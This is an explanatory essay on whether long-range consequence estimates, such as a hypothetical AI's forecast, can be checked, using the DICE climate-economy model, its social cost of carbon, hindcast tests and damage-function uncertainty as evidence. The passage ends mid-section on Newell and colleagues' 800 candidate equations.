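# Can AI estimates of civilization-scale consequences be checked? The evidence from climate-economy models

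## How a climate-economy model estimates the consequences of a decision

An integrated assessment model (IAM) combines several fields, here economics and climate science, in one set of equations to estimate the long-run effects of a decision. A carbon tax or a new coal plant changes the economy's emissions, which change the climate over decades, and the changed climate affects harvests and incomes. No single discipline covers all these steps. In the 1970s, economists began to build models that cover them all. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992 and last revised, with Lint Barrage of ETH Zurich, as DICE-2023. Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics and died on 30 October 2026 (Yohe 2026, *Remembering William D. Nordhaus*).

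Suppose a government asks an AI system about a large project, and the system estimates that the project will raise world output in 2126 by 3%. How could an evaluator tell whether this is right? The system's answer is a consequence estimate, a statement of how the world will differ, by how much and with what probability, if people take one action and not another. It is already flawed because it leaves out the probability. Economists have published such estimates from DICE and related models for more than thirty years. Few estimates that reach a century ahead have had so much scrutiny, and other economists, climate scientists and philosophers have criticized nearly every part of them.

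*Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant 2017) divides IAMs into two main kinds by their level of detail. Detailed process models, such as MESSAGE and REMIND, represent energy technologies or particular climate impacts in detail, and their users don't have to express the total harm as a single sum of money. Benefit-cost models are much smaller and do express it that way. They include DICE; PAGE, which Chris Hope developed at Cambridge; and FUND, which the economist Richard Tol began. A small model can compare the whole cost of a policy with its whole benefit, but it provides little detail about any one region or industry. The two kinds also depend on each other. For example, DICE-2023 assumes that the world could replace all fossil fuels in 2050 at a price of $515 per ton of carbon dioxide, which is the median from a comparison of detailed models.

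A benefit-cost model needs a common unit to add everything up. Nordhaus (2011) illustrated this in *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* with an economy that produces only corn. People can eat the corn now or store some against poor harvests in a hotter future. To choose sensibly, they must compare the value of corn today with its value later. In DICE, "corn" stands for everything people consume, in principle including health, leisure and the services of nature.

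### Once round the loop

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, set out all the main equations of DICE-2023. They had given most of the parameter values in the working paper that preceded it, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. The model has one world economy, which makes one product, and it moves forward in steps of five years. Each step starts with production:

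Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output before any losses, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads) and L is labor, for which the model uses the whole population. A is productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. The model takes population from United Nations projections and productivity from long-run growth forecasts. Capital is the only input that depends on choices within the model, since people invest whatever they do not consume.

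Output brings emissions with it:

E = (σ × Y + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

Here σ is the carbon intensity of the economy. It was about 0.29 tons of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output in 2020 and falls at first by 1.5% a year. The control rate μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents, which was about 5% in 2020.

Emissions become warming in two stages. A carbon-cycle module works out how much of the gas stays in the air, a share that rises as the land and the oceans fill up. The amount in the air, M, then determines the extra heat that the planet retains:

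F = 3.93 × log₂(M / M in 1765) + the contribution of other gases

Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts per square meter to F. Two more equations convert F into a rise in temperature, T. One represents the upper ocean, which responds within a few years, and the other represents the deep ocean, which has a time constant of 236 years. A doubling eventually warms the surface by 3.93 × (0.324 + 0.440), or 3.0 °C.

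Warming then reduces output, through the damage function:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Ω is the share of output lost. It comes to 3.1% at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C, on a coefficient that Barrage and Nordhaus took partly from published studies and partly from their own judgment. Cutting emissions costs output too:

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and θ is the share it would take to cut all of them, which falls from about 11% in 2020 to 2.7% by 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper. The exponent makes the first cuts cheaper than later ones. With these numbers, removing half of all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, and removing the other half a further 9%.

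The output left for people to consume or invest is (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y. A loss now leaves less capital for the next five years, which reduces output and slightly lowers emissions.

The last equation scores the whole path:

W = the sum over all periods of L × U(c) × Π

U(c) is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consumption c. It rises more slowly as c grows, so an extra dollar adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one. Π is a weight that shrinks over time according to the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the model scales down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. A user can fix a policy and calculate its consequences, or use a solver to find the savings and control rates that maximize W. Running eleven scenarios over 500 years took 12 seconds on a good 2021 desktop computer.

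A decision's consequences are then the difference between two runs. In the baseline run, which extends the policies of 2023 indefinitely, the world in 2100 is 3.6 °C warmer than in 1765 and loses 4.4% of its output to climate damage. In the run that maximizes W, warming reaches 2.6 °C and the loss is 2.3%. Barrage and Nordhaus put the present value of the improvement at about $120 trillion, slightly less than one year of world output.

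### One extra ton

The smallest decision the model can evaluate is the emission of one more ton. The social cost of carbon is the present money value of all the harm that the ton does. In symbols:

SCC = −(change in W per extra ton emitted) / (change in W per extra dollar consumed)

The numerator is a loss of well-being, and the denominator converts it into dollars of the year in which the ton is emitted. One way to calculate the ratio is to run the model twice, changing only one thing in the second run by adding one ton of carbon dioxide in, say, 2020. The modeler subtracts each year's consumption in the second run from that in the first, discounts the differences and adds them up. Barrage and Nordhaus took a shortcut and calculated the same ratio from quantities that the solver computes while solving the model.

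The working paper gives enough intermediate figures to estimate the ton's effect roughly by hand for a single year, 2100. (Its baseline is a little warmer than the published one, at 3.8 °C, and its social cost of carbon a little lower, at $61.) A rule of thumb from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, puts warming at about 0.45 °C per trillion tons of carbon dioxide, so one ton warms the world by a little under half a trillionth of a degree. At 3.8 °C of warming, the damage function rises by 2 × 0.003467 × 3.8, or 2.6% of output, per additional degree. World output in 2100 is $774 trillion in this version, so an additional degree costs about $20 trillion a year, and the ton's share is about $9. The average discount rate up to 2100 is 3.9% a year, which over eighty years divides the $9 by about 21 and leaves a little over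 40 cents. The amounts for all the years the model covers, calculated the same way, add up to the $61.

In the published version, the total is $66 on the baseline and $50 on the path that maximizes W, because the same ton does less harm in a cooler world. A ton emitted in 2050 costs $175 on the baseline, because the world is warmer and much richer by then.

These figures have changed considerably over time. Barrage and Nordhaus got $18 when they reran the 1992 model, compared with $61 in the working paper, and they attributed the rise to changed views of damage, discount rates and output. Current estimates also differ between teams. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, a 2022 paper built on a newer model called GIVE, reports a mean of $185 and a 5–95% range of $44 to $413, using a discount rate well below the one in DICE's baseline. Cai (2025) points out in *Modeling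 Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that DICE, by contrast, is deterministic, so one set of inputs gives one path and no probabilities.

To estimate the effect of one extra ton of emissions, a modeler subtracts one run from another that shares every assumption about population, productivity and technology. The modeler can therefore compute the effect to the cent while being very unsure of world output in 2100. Nobody will ever be able to measure that effect, because there will be no second Earth without the ton to compare with ours.

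### What it means to check a model

Most DICE results are conditional projections, which describe what would happen if certain conditions held, so they can't be checked as simply as a forecast of rain tomorrow. The 3.6 °C baseline assumes that the policies of 2023 continue, and it excludes policies that governments have only announced. If governments tighten their policies and the world warms by 2.5 °C instead, that would not make the baseline wrong. A fair test would put the actual emissions into the model's equations and compare the resulting temperature with the observed one. The optimal run is harder to test. It assumes that every nation joins a common carbon policy from 2025, which did not happen, so no future observation can test it directly. Such conditions are legitimate, but modelers can also use them to excuse any error, so an evaluator should want them written down beforehand.

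A model's agreement with data can also be misleading. In DICE-2023, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide causes 3.0 °C of warming, which matches the IPCC's central value. The match is not evidence for the model, because Barrage and Nordhaus adjusted the parameters to produce it. This tuning, called calibration, is legitimate, but testing a model requires data that were not used to calibrate it.

Some modelers use one set of records both to tune a model and to test it, by tuning on the first part and comparing the results with the second. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discussed this practice in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, which concerned models of groundwater and buried nuclear waste that American regulators had to rely on. They observed that the second comparison typically turns out badly and the modelers tune again,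 so the second part of the data is also used for calibration.

Their larger complaint was about the word "verified." Verifying a model means establishing that it is true, and they argued that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system, because such systems are open, meaning that something the model leaves out can always intervene. In their example, a researcher says that if it rains tomorrow she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere but incomplete. If the visitor instead found her at her desk and concluded that it must be raining, that could be wrong too, because she may have decided to work at home on a fine day. Calling a model true because its output fits the observations is the same mistake as the visitor's. A model with quite different equations might fit equally well, or two errors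 in this one might cancel out.

"Validation" can mean something more modest, that a thing has no detectable defects, as with a valid contract or a valid argument. Oreskes and colleagues were willing to call computer code valid in that sense, but they objected when the US Department of Energy used the word to mean determining that a model reflects how the real world behaves.

Checking only for internal consistency still catches many errors. In *Logical and empirical flaws in applications of simple climate-economy models*, Füssel (2006) accepted the general approach of DICE and looked only for inconsistencies in studies that had used it. In the 1999 version, one formula for the present value of consumption discounted each year by the growth of consumption per person. That growth then cancels out of the sum, so with population and the other settings held fixed, the result depends only on consumption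 in the first period. The formula would have scored a policy that left people twice as rich in 2100 no higher than one that did not. In another case, the published text suggested one method of discounting, but the code, which its author supplied on request, used another. Anyone with the equations and the code can find such faults now, without waiting to see what happens by 2100.

Oreskes and colleagues still accepted that a model can be confirmed, meaning that it gains support by passing tests it could have failed. Confirmation grows with the number and variety of the tests, but a confirmed model may still fail to predict the future. They cited a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared the predictions of groundwater models with what had happened years later. None of the five models had predicted the future accurately, though models of this kind had often fitted the past well.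 Usually either the modelers' basic picture of the system was wrong or something had changed that they did not anticipate.

Nothing empirical can be verified in this strict sense. Oreskes and colleagues said this of scientific hypotheses in general, and they expected the same to hold for many economic and "artificial intelligence models." Failing to meet this standard therefore doesn't count against DICE or an AI system in particular. Other modelers also did not adopt their vocabulary. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential and others called it impossible. Whichever terms are used, one can still ask of any model which tests it could have failed and how many of those it passed.

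For forecasts that state a probability there is a standard way of keeping count. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on two days:

- It rains on Monday: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- It stays dry on Tuesday: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

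The average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had been tempted to game the scoring system instead of saying what they expected. With this score, forecasters get the best result on average by stating an honest probability. Brier's version added the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the days, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who knew only that it would rain three times in ten, and said 30% every day, would have scored 0.42, and the difference measures how well the forecaster could tell one day from another.

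### The estimate for 2126

The AI system's 3% is a large amount of money, about as much as the entire loss from 3 °C of warming in DICE-2023. But the world economy would need to grow only 0.03 percentage points a year faster to end up 3% bigger after a hundred years.

This limits what we can learn by waiting for the outcome. When Barrage and Nordhaus allowed for uncertainty about growth, they gave the average growth rate of consumption per person a standard deviation of one percentage point a year. Over a century, a difference of one standard deviation multiplies or divides consumption per person by about 2.7. An economist in 2126 who knew world output exactly could not detect a 3% effect within that range, and would have no world without the project for comparison. If output were higher than everyone expected, the project might be the cause, but so might many other things.

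An evaluator can't use the Brier score to check the claim as it stands either, because the system gave no probability. Even if it had given a 70% chance of a gain between 1% and 5%, calculating the score would require an outcome, and the outcome here is a difference that nobody observes. An evaluator could score the same system on other questions that settle within months, but would then have to argue that skill over months is evidence of skill over a century.

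The evaluator can therefore check only the parts of the estimate, and a bare 3% is harder to check this way than an estimate from DICE. Nordhaus published his equations, so a reader with a pocket calculator can follow a ton of carbon dioxide through the model to 2100, and Füssel was able to find a formula that didn't account for the future. The AI system's answer includes no steps to retrace, so an evaluator would first have to ask the system for each quantity that links the project to the 3%, its value, and the data behind that value.

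## How past projections compare with what happened

DICE is more than thirty years old, so evaluators can already compare some of its early projections with what happened. They can also run a hindcast, in which they give the model data only up to some past date and use it to predict what came after. A fifty-year forecast can only be tested with a hindcast, because DICE is less than fifty years old and a hindcast can start long before the model was built.

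### Predicting the twentieth century from its early decades

A hindcast can test only a model that generates its own forecasts. PAGE and FUND take economic growth from outside scenarios, so they have no growth forecasts of their own to test. DICE contains an explicit growth model. *Model confirmation in climate economics* (Millner and McDermott, 2016) tested how well that model would have predicted growth in the United States, which has detailed records from 1870 and was at the technological frontier for much of the twentieth century.

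The growth model combines capital, labor and productivity through the production function described above. Forecasting with it also requires a rule for future productivity. In DICE, productivity growth declines slowly from an initial rate toward a lower one, so the modeler has to estimate the initial rate and the speed of the decline from data. Millner and McDermott estimated both, with 95% confidence intervals, from a stretch of US history. They used the ends of those intervals to project high and low paths for output over the following decades, then checked whether actual output had stayed between them.

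The test used the actual size of the later workforce, so any error had to come from productivity or capital. The model probably did better than it would have in a real forecast, because a forecaster in 1920 could not have known about the baby boom.

The forecast from 1920 still failed. The productivity rule fitted the years from 1870 to 1920 well, but it substantially underestimated technological progress in the second half of the twentieth century. The error compounded because underestimating productivity also meant underestimating output, and therefore investment and capital. Millner and McDermott thought that economists in 1920 would have found the forecast plausible. The data available to those economists contained no sign of the surge in productivity that followed the Second World War.

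A forecast from a single starting date can fail by chance, so the researchers repeated the test for every year from 1900 to 1980. Each time, they trained the model on the previous thirty years and forecast the next thirty. For most of the 81 starting years, actual growth fell outside the forecast interval. Errors over thirty years matter for climate-economy models because, with common settings for DICE, half of the social cost of carbon depends on what happens within that time.

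They also made fifty-year forecasts from each year between 1920 and 1960. The forecasts made before the war did badly, and those made well after it did well. An evaluator who looked only at the most recent sixty years of data would have seen just the good ones and concluded that the model could forecast half a century ahead. But the later forecasts were easier to get right, because by 1960 the training data already included part of the postwar surge and the next fifty years brought no break of the same size, which nobody in 1960 could have known.

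The count of missed years calls for caution because the 81 forecasts overlap heavily. The years from 1900 to 2010 contain fewer than four separate thirty-year periods, so a single surprise can spoil dozens of forecasts. All the forecasts also concern one country. And the intervals cover only parametric uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model's equations, assuming the equations are right. They don't account for depressions and wars, so even a model with the right equations would miss more often than the one time in twenty that "95%" implies. The misses are therefore weaker evidence against the productivity rule than they first appear, but it is still a mistake to treat such an interval as the whole uncertainty about future output.

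The hindcast also does not directly test the growth path in DICE-2023. Barrage and Nordhaus took that path from published estimates, which would need to be compared separately with what happened.

### The 1992 model in 2017

Nordhaus carried out the second test himself. In *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus 2018), he ran the 1992 model's code on 2017 software and compared its results with those of the latest version. The 1992 model used data from the mid-1980s, so its figures for 2015 are in effect thirty-year forecasts.

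| | 2015, from 1992 model | 2015, from 2017 model | 2100, from 1992 model | 2100, from 2017 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 6.9 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| World output ($ trillion) | 78 | 105 | 219 | 816 |
| Industrial CO₂ emissions (billion tons a year) | 42.3 | 35.7 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| CO₂ in the air (parts per million) | 399 | 400 | 670 | 854 |
| Warming (°C) | 1.16 | 0.85 | 3.20 | 4.29 |
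| Social cost of carbon ($ per ton) | 4.54 | 30.98 | 11.79 | 265.73 |

Monetary values are in 2010 dollars. The 2017 model's figures for 2015 are historical data, except for the social cost of carbon, which nobody can observe.

Output in 2015 was 35% higher than the 1992 model projected, but most of that gap came from a change in measurement rather than a forecasting error. The 1992 model converted each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Later versions use purchasing power, which adjusts for lower prices in poor countries and so gives their economies more weight.

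The most accurate projection in the table is the 1992 model's carbon dioxide concentration for 2015, which was within one part per million of the actual level even though the model's emissions were 18% too high. Two errors seem to have canceled out. When Nordhaus put the newer carbon cycle into the old model without changing emissions, the projected concentration in 2100 rose by 34%. The 1992 version had therefore been removing carbon dioxide from the air too quickly, an error that a check of the 2015 concentration alone would have missed.

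The temperature error is harder to determine. In the table, the 1992 model is 0.31 °C too warm for 2015, but Nordhaus put the excess at 0.06 °C in a separate comparison with early IPCC projections.

The columns for 2100 compare two projections, so they show how much Nordhaus changed his projections, but not how wrong he was. The largest change is in projected output, which rose by a factor of 3.7 (he rounded it to 3½). To find the causes, he altered the 1992 model one piece at a time until it became the 2017 model. Correcting the starting level in 2015 multiplied output in 2100 by 1.35, and the new productivity assumptions multiplied it by 3.17. Early versions had assumed that productivity growth would fall sharply after 2025, in line with a "stagnationist" view common among modelers at the time. The change looks smaller when expressed as growth rates. Between 2015 and 2100, output per person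 grows by about 0.8% a year in the old model and about 1.9% in the new one. Compounded over 85 years, that gap of about one percentage point accounts for most of the increase in output that the corrected starting level doesn't explain.

Nordhaus's projection of warming in 2100 rose by 34%, from 3.2 °C to 4.3 °C. His estimate of the damage from 3 °C of warming rose more, by about 60%, from 1.3% to 2.1% of output. He admitted that he had "cobbled together" the original damage function from very rudimentary information, since no established one existed in the early 1990s.

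All these changes affect the social cost of carbon. The 1992 model did not report one, so Nordhaus calculated it afterwards and found that the figure for 2015 had risen from about $5 to $31, or by a factor of 6.8. That factor is approximately a product:

1.66 (carbon cycle) × 1.59 (damage function) × 1.47 (utility function) × 1.36 (starting output) × 1.15 (productivity growth) × 1.12 (everything else)

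Nordhaus concluded that the major revisions had come from the economics. This is true of the total, since the four economic changes together multiply the figure by 3.7, but the largest single change was to the carbon cycle, which is in the physical half of the model. The starting figure is also uncertain. It is well below the $18 from Barrage and Nordhaus's later rerun, perhaps partly because of differences in converting the old code to new units. Nordhaus warned that such conversions are not always trivial, since the inflation adjustment alone could be a factor of anywhere from about 1.5 to 2, depending on the price index.

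### Were such large revisions to be expected?

Nordhaus's answer was that they were. He divided each revision by an estimate of how uncertain the projection was, measured as a standard deviation:

error ratio = (2017 projection − 1992 projection) / standard deviation

For output in 2100, the revision divided by the standard deviation is (816 − 219) / 581, or 1.03. Most of the ratios were below 1, and the highest was 1.22, for temperature. A revision of about one standard deviation is ordinary. Nordhaus argued that long-run growth is so uncertain that nobody should be surprised by the large changes in his projections of output and the social cost of carbon, and that these projections would probably change a great deal again.

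The weak point in this comparison is the standard deviation of $581 trillion, which comes from simulations with the 2016 version of DICE. Nordhaus drew the uncertain parameters at random many times and recorded how widely the results varied. Users of the 1992 model had no such figure. Nordhaus acknowledged that estimating the errors in retrospect was a drawback, but for output it determines how large the revision looks relative to the expected error. The spread of a growth forecast increases with its level, and by 2016 the projected level was almost four times what it had been in 1992. The standard deviation is 71% of the 2016 projection. If Nordhaus had applied the same 71% to his 1992 projection, the standard deviation would have been about $155 trillion, and the revision would have been nearly four times that.

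The paper also contains an older estimate of the uncertainty, from 2007, which puts the standard deviation of output at $206 trillion. With this figure, the error ratio is 2.9 instead of 1.03. Removing the whole correction to the starting level, which may reflect a change in measurement, still leaves a ratio of 2.5. Forecasts of output have a long upper tail, so a result that far above the center is less improbable than it would be on a bell curve, but it is still more unusual than a ratio of 1.03 implies. The 2007 estimate came fifteen years after the first model.

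The choice of uncertainty estimate matters much less for the physical quantities. Switching from the newer standard deviation to the older one changes the temperature ratio from 1.22 to 1.09 and the ratio for carbon dioxide in the air from 0.79 to 1.14. Nordhaus's reply therefore holds for the climate half of DICE, but for output it holds only with an uncertainty estimate he made after changing his mind.

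A low ratio is only weak evidence of a good projection, because forecasters can lower it by reporting more uncertainty. Nordhaus also pointed out that the ratios probably understate the final error, because they cover only the revisions made by 2017, and the 2017 projection will have errors of its own.

### The record of climate models

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970 with the temperatures that followed. Each comparison ran from the year of publication to 2017 at the latest. Because the projections were forecasts, modelers could not have tuned their models to the temperatures used to test them.

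In a simple comparison of warming over time, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four had projected too much warming and three too little. To separate errors in the physics from errors in the assumed emissions, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed per unit of forcing, the extra heat that the planet retains:

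implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The paper uses 3.7 watts per square meter as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the model that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it actually did, largely because Hansen's team expected more methane and more halocarbons, the group of gases that includes CFCs. After adjusting for this, the model overestimated warming per unit of forcing by roughly a fifth (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the margin of error. Nordhaus's 1992 model also overestimated forcing, partly because its CFC figures predated the success of the Montreal Protocol, which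 phased those gases out.

The 17 projections also include one by Nordhaus from 1977. It overestimated warming, but the warming it projected per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

A noisy record gives wide confidence intervals, which make it easier for a projection to count as consistent with the data, so Hausfather and colleagues also calculated a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting no change scores 0. The average was 0.69. Predicting no change is a weak benchmark today, but it was a serious one in the 1970s, when scientists thought that the world had been cooling for decades. Correcting for forcing made more projections consistent with the data, but the average skill score was still 0.69.

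Some of the early successes were also partly luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time oceans take to warm, which made their projected warming too fast. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow, and the two errors partly canceled. A 2019 RealClimate post argued that the success of both simple and complex models should increase confidence that current ones are right "for mostly the right reasons." That is reasonable to infer from the whole set of models, but not from any one of these early ones.

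The newest models have a more mixed record. Hausfather updated the comparison in December 2025, in a post that Skeptical Science republished as *Comparing climate models with observations*. The average of the models from around 2004 closely matched the warming since 1970, while the average from around 2011 warmed about 10% too fast. The average of the latest generation, from around 2020, warmed 23–25% too fast because some of those models are very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Over the past two decades, however, the older models warmed too slowly and the latest ones were about right. Hausfather thought it was too early to tell whether the recent acceleration in warming would last or was partly natural variation.

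Climate scientists had given the "hot" models less weight because they did not match the observed record, which may have been a mistake. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports that a team at ETH Zurich led by Gergana Gyuleva removed natural variation from the record and found that it had reduced warming between 1981 and 2014, the same years earlier studies had used to grade the models. The team also compared the models with satellite measurements of the radiation entering and leaving the atmosphere. Using both tests, its best estimate of the short-term warming from doubled carbon dioxide was 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C. Gyuleva said the result needs confirmation, and Drew Shindell of Duke University was not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good yardstick.

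If the result holds, three unusually cool decades made some good climate models look bad. Millner and McDermott found the same problem in the growth data, but with the opposite effect, because a calm half-century would have made a poor growth model look good. Both test periods were long by ordinary standards but still not typical. The climate dispute is over a smaller difference, though. Climate scientists are arguing over a quarter more or less warming, while Nordhaus's projection of output in 2100 changed by a factor of almost four.

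### Why physics passed and economics did not

Hausfather and colleagues adjusted the climate projections for actual forcing, and Millner and McDermott ran DICE with the actual labor supply, so neither test counted errors in those inputs. The climate test then measured how well the models projected the response of the atmosphere and oceans to extra heat, and the physics of that response was the same in 2017 as in 1970. The economic test measured mainly how well DICE projected productivity.

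Giving the model the actual productivity figures too would not help. Productivity is the part of output that capital and labor do not explain, so anyone who knows it has already used the output that the model is supposed to predict. Productivity reflects everything from electrification to better management, and Millner and McDermott observed that economists have no law-like theory of how it changes over the long run. They compared growth theory to the theory of natural selection, which explains why species differ but does not predict how they will adapt next. They also tried two models in which research and investment generate productivity growth, but these did no better. Either the model was not in a form that they could fit to data, or its predictions became wildly unstable after they fitted it.

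Physicists can also test parts of a climate model separately. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, checks how a model responds to a sudden disturbance by using the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which briefly disturbed the climate while instruments recorded the effects. It also compares the warming of the two hemispheres, to catch models that get the global average right only because errors in the effects of greenhouse gases and of aerosols (fine particles, which mostly cool the planet) offset each other. Comparing the hemispheres could have exposed the canceling errors in the 1970s models. Long-run growth offers few such experiments, and the measure being predicted can change, as it did when economists switched exchange rates, whereas a part per million of carbon dioxide meant the same in 2017 as in 1992.

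Productivity growth is hard to forecast even over shorter periods. Crafts and Mills estimated that its underlying rate in US business had declined steadily over fifty years, from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Even so, they found that recent trends were a poor guide to actual medium-term growth, which they called "quite unpredictable."

Economists can acknowledge the uncertainty in long-run projections by giving wide intervals. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested how often outcomes fell inside the intervals of several simple statistical models. For variables that drift without returning to a fixed average, the successful model was a random walk, which uses the latest value as its best guess and widens the interval as the horizon lengthens. Its intervals contained the outcomes about as often as intended at 10 and 25 years. None of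 the models had reliable intervals at 50 years, yet a DICE run that starts in 2025 must project output in 2100, 75 years ahead, and long after.

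## Estimating damage at temperatures not yet observed

Economists can test a growth model against more than a century of output records, but they have no record of a modern economy in a world 3 °C warmer than in 1765. DICE must still estimate the loss at that temperature to calculate a social cost of carbon, and it does so with a damage function. Barrage and Nordhaus called this the "thorniest issue in climate-change economics."

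### One loss and an assumed shape

The damage equation in DICE-2023, 0.003467 × T², has room for a second term, proportional to the warming T itself, but Barrage and Nordhaus set that term to zero. This left only one number to estimate, so a single loss at a single temperature determines the entire curve. They chose 3 °C and added up three losses:

- 1.62% of output, from a synthesis of published damage studies
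- 1%, from a study of tipping points, which are changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet that are hard to reverse once they begin
- 0.5%, from their own judgment, for harms that the studies leave out

The sum is 3.12%, and dividing it by 3² gives the coefficient. Only about half of the total comes from the synthesis of damage studies, which generally omit extreme events, biodiversity loss, ocean acidification and social unrest.

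The equation gives a loss of 12.5% at 6 °C, but no evidence about a world that hot went into the figure. It is four times the 3.12% loss at 3 °C, because doubling the warming quadruples the loss in any equation of this form. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the function at high temperatures because they had calibrated it for warming of 1 to 4 °C. They also noted that a quadratic curve does not reflect damage that begins abruptly at a threshold.

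Other readings of the literature give much larger losses. In an alternative run, Barrage and Nordhaus assumed a 9% loss at 3 °C, a middle figure from the work of Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner. This raised the social cost of carbon for 2020 from $66 in the baseline to $124. Some modelers let users choose the damage function. Climate Interactive's *En‑ROADS June 2023* (2023) describes a public climate simulator with a menu of damage functions, including one that users can fill in with their own numbers.

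Surveys of damage studies can also contain plain mistakes. In 2009 Richard Tol, who began FUND, published a widely read survey of fourteen estimates. Two of them, both from the PAGE model, were missing their minus signs, so losses appeared as gains. Tol's curve showed a net benefit from the first 2 °C or so of warming. He published a correction in 2014, and the journal's editors published another in 2015 because errors remained. The corrected and updated curve no longer showed the benefit. *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) cites Tol's 2014 version for the range of the early central estimates, which ran from a loss of 11.5% of world output to a gain of 0.1%, for warming of 2.5 to 5.4 °C. With so few estimates and so wide a range, one wrong sign can noticeably change the shape of a fitted curve.

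### Two curves that agree up to 1.5 °C

Suppose that the true damage function had an additional term that was tiny at first and grew quickly. Curve A below is the one in DICE-2023. Curve B is invented for illustration. Both give the loss as a percentage of output:

A = 0.3467 × T²

B = 0.3467 × T² + 0.005 × T⁶

| Warming | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.35% | 0.35% |
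| 1.5 °C | 0.78% | 0.84% |
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 6.8% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 26% |

The world has warmed by roughly 1.5 °C so far, and at that level the curves differ by 0.06% of output. World growth varies by far more than that from year to year, so nobody could tell from the record which curve was right. At 4 °C the curves differ by about 20% of output. Economists who worry about catastrophic losses have proposed terms about as steep as the one in curve B.

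### Inferring damage from the weather

Economists can estimate the effect of temperature from national output records instead of collecting estimates sector by sector. They compare a country's growth in hot years with its growth in cooler ones, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as its institutions. They also subtract the effects of anything that happened to all countries in the same year, such as a world recession. The remaining variation in temperature is close to random, so if output varies with it, the weather is probably the cause.

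Melissa Dell and colleagues used this method in 2012 and found that a year 1 °C hotter than usual cut growth in poor countries by about 1.4 percentage points but had no clear effect in rich ones. In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel fitted a curve instead of a straight line. On their curve, growth peaked at an average annual temperature of about 13 °C, so warming helped cold countries and hurt hot ones. They projected that unchecked warming would reduce world income by 23% by 2100. The DICE-2023 equation gives a loss of 6.4% for the 4.3 °C of warming in that scenario.

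Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year and its climate becomes permanently hotter. If the heat lowers the level of output by 1%, the economy is still 1% poorer after 75 years than it would otherwise have been. If the heat instead lowers the growth rate by one percentage point, the loss compounds, and the economy is 52% poorer after 75 years.

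The year after a hot spell provides evidence on this. If heat affects only the level, output recovers when the temperature returns to normal, and growth is briefly faster than usual. In symbols, where β is the effect of temperature on the level of output:

growth this year = β × (this year's temperature) − β × (last year's temperature) + other influences

If heat lowers output only temporarily, growth should rebound the next year, so last year's temperature should have an effect of the same size as this year's but of opposite sign. If heat permanently lowers growth, there is no such rebound. Dell's team had read their results as evidence of lasting effects on growth. Newell and colleagues pointed out that the effect of earlier temperatures reversed sign in those results, which suggests a rebound. They then reran the 2015 team's equations with earlier years' temperatures included. The effects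 again reversed sign, and they could not distinguish the cumulative effect on growth from zero in any of these versions.

More recent work increasingly falls in between. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) reviews these studies and reports growing evidence for persistent effects, in which growth stays low for some years and then returns to its old rate. If the effects are even slightly less than permanent, the projected loss is much smaller. The October 2026 version of the paper runs the equations from several such studies with the same assumptions about population, growth and climate. Its central estimates of the loss to US output in 2100 range from 0.4% to 3.4%, a lower and narrower range than the studies originally reported. The higher figures come from recent work with more flexible methods. All these estimates cover only market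 output in one rich country, and leave out deaths from heat, for example.

### Eight hundred equations

Economic theory does not determine which equation to use, so Newell and colleagues tried to let the data choose. They combined the options that researchers had used, or plausibly could have:

5 forms for temperature × 5 forms for rainfall × 4 treatments of level and growth × 8 sets of controls for other trends = 800 equations

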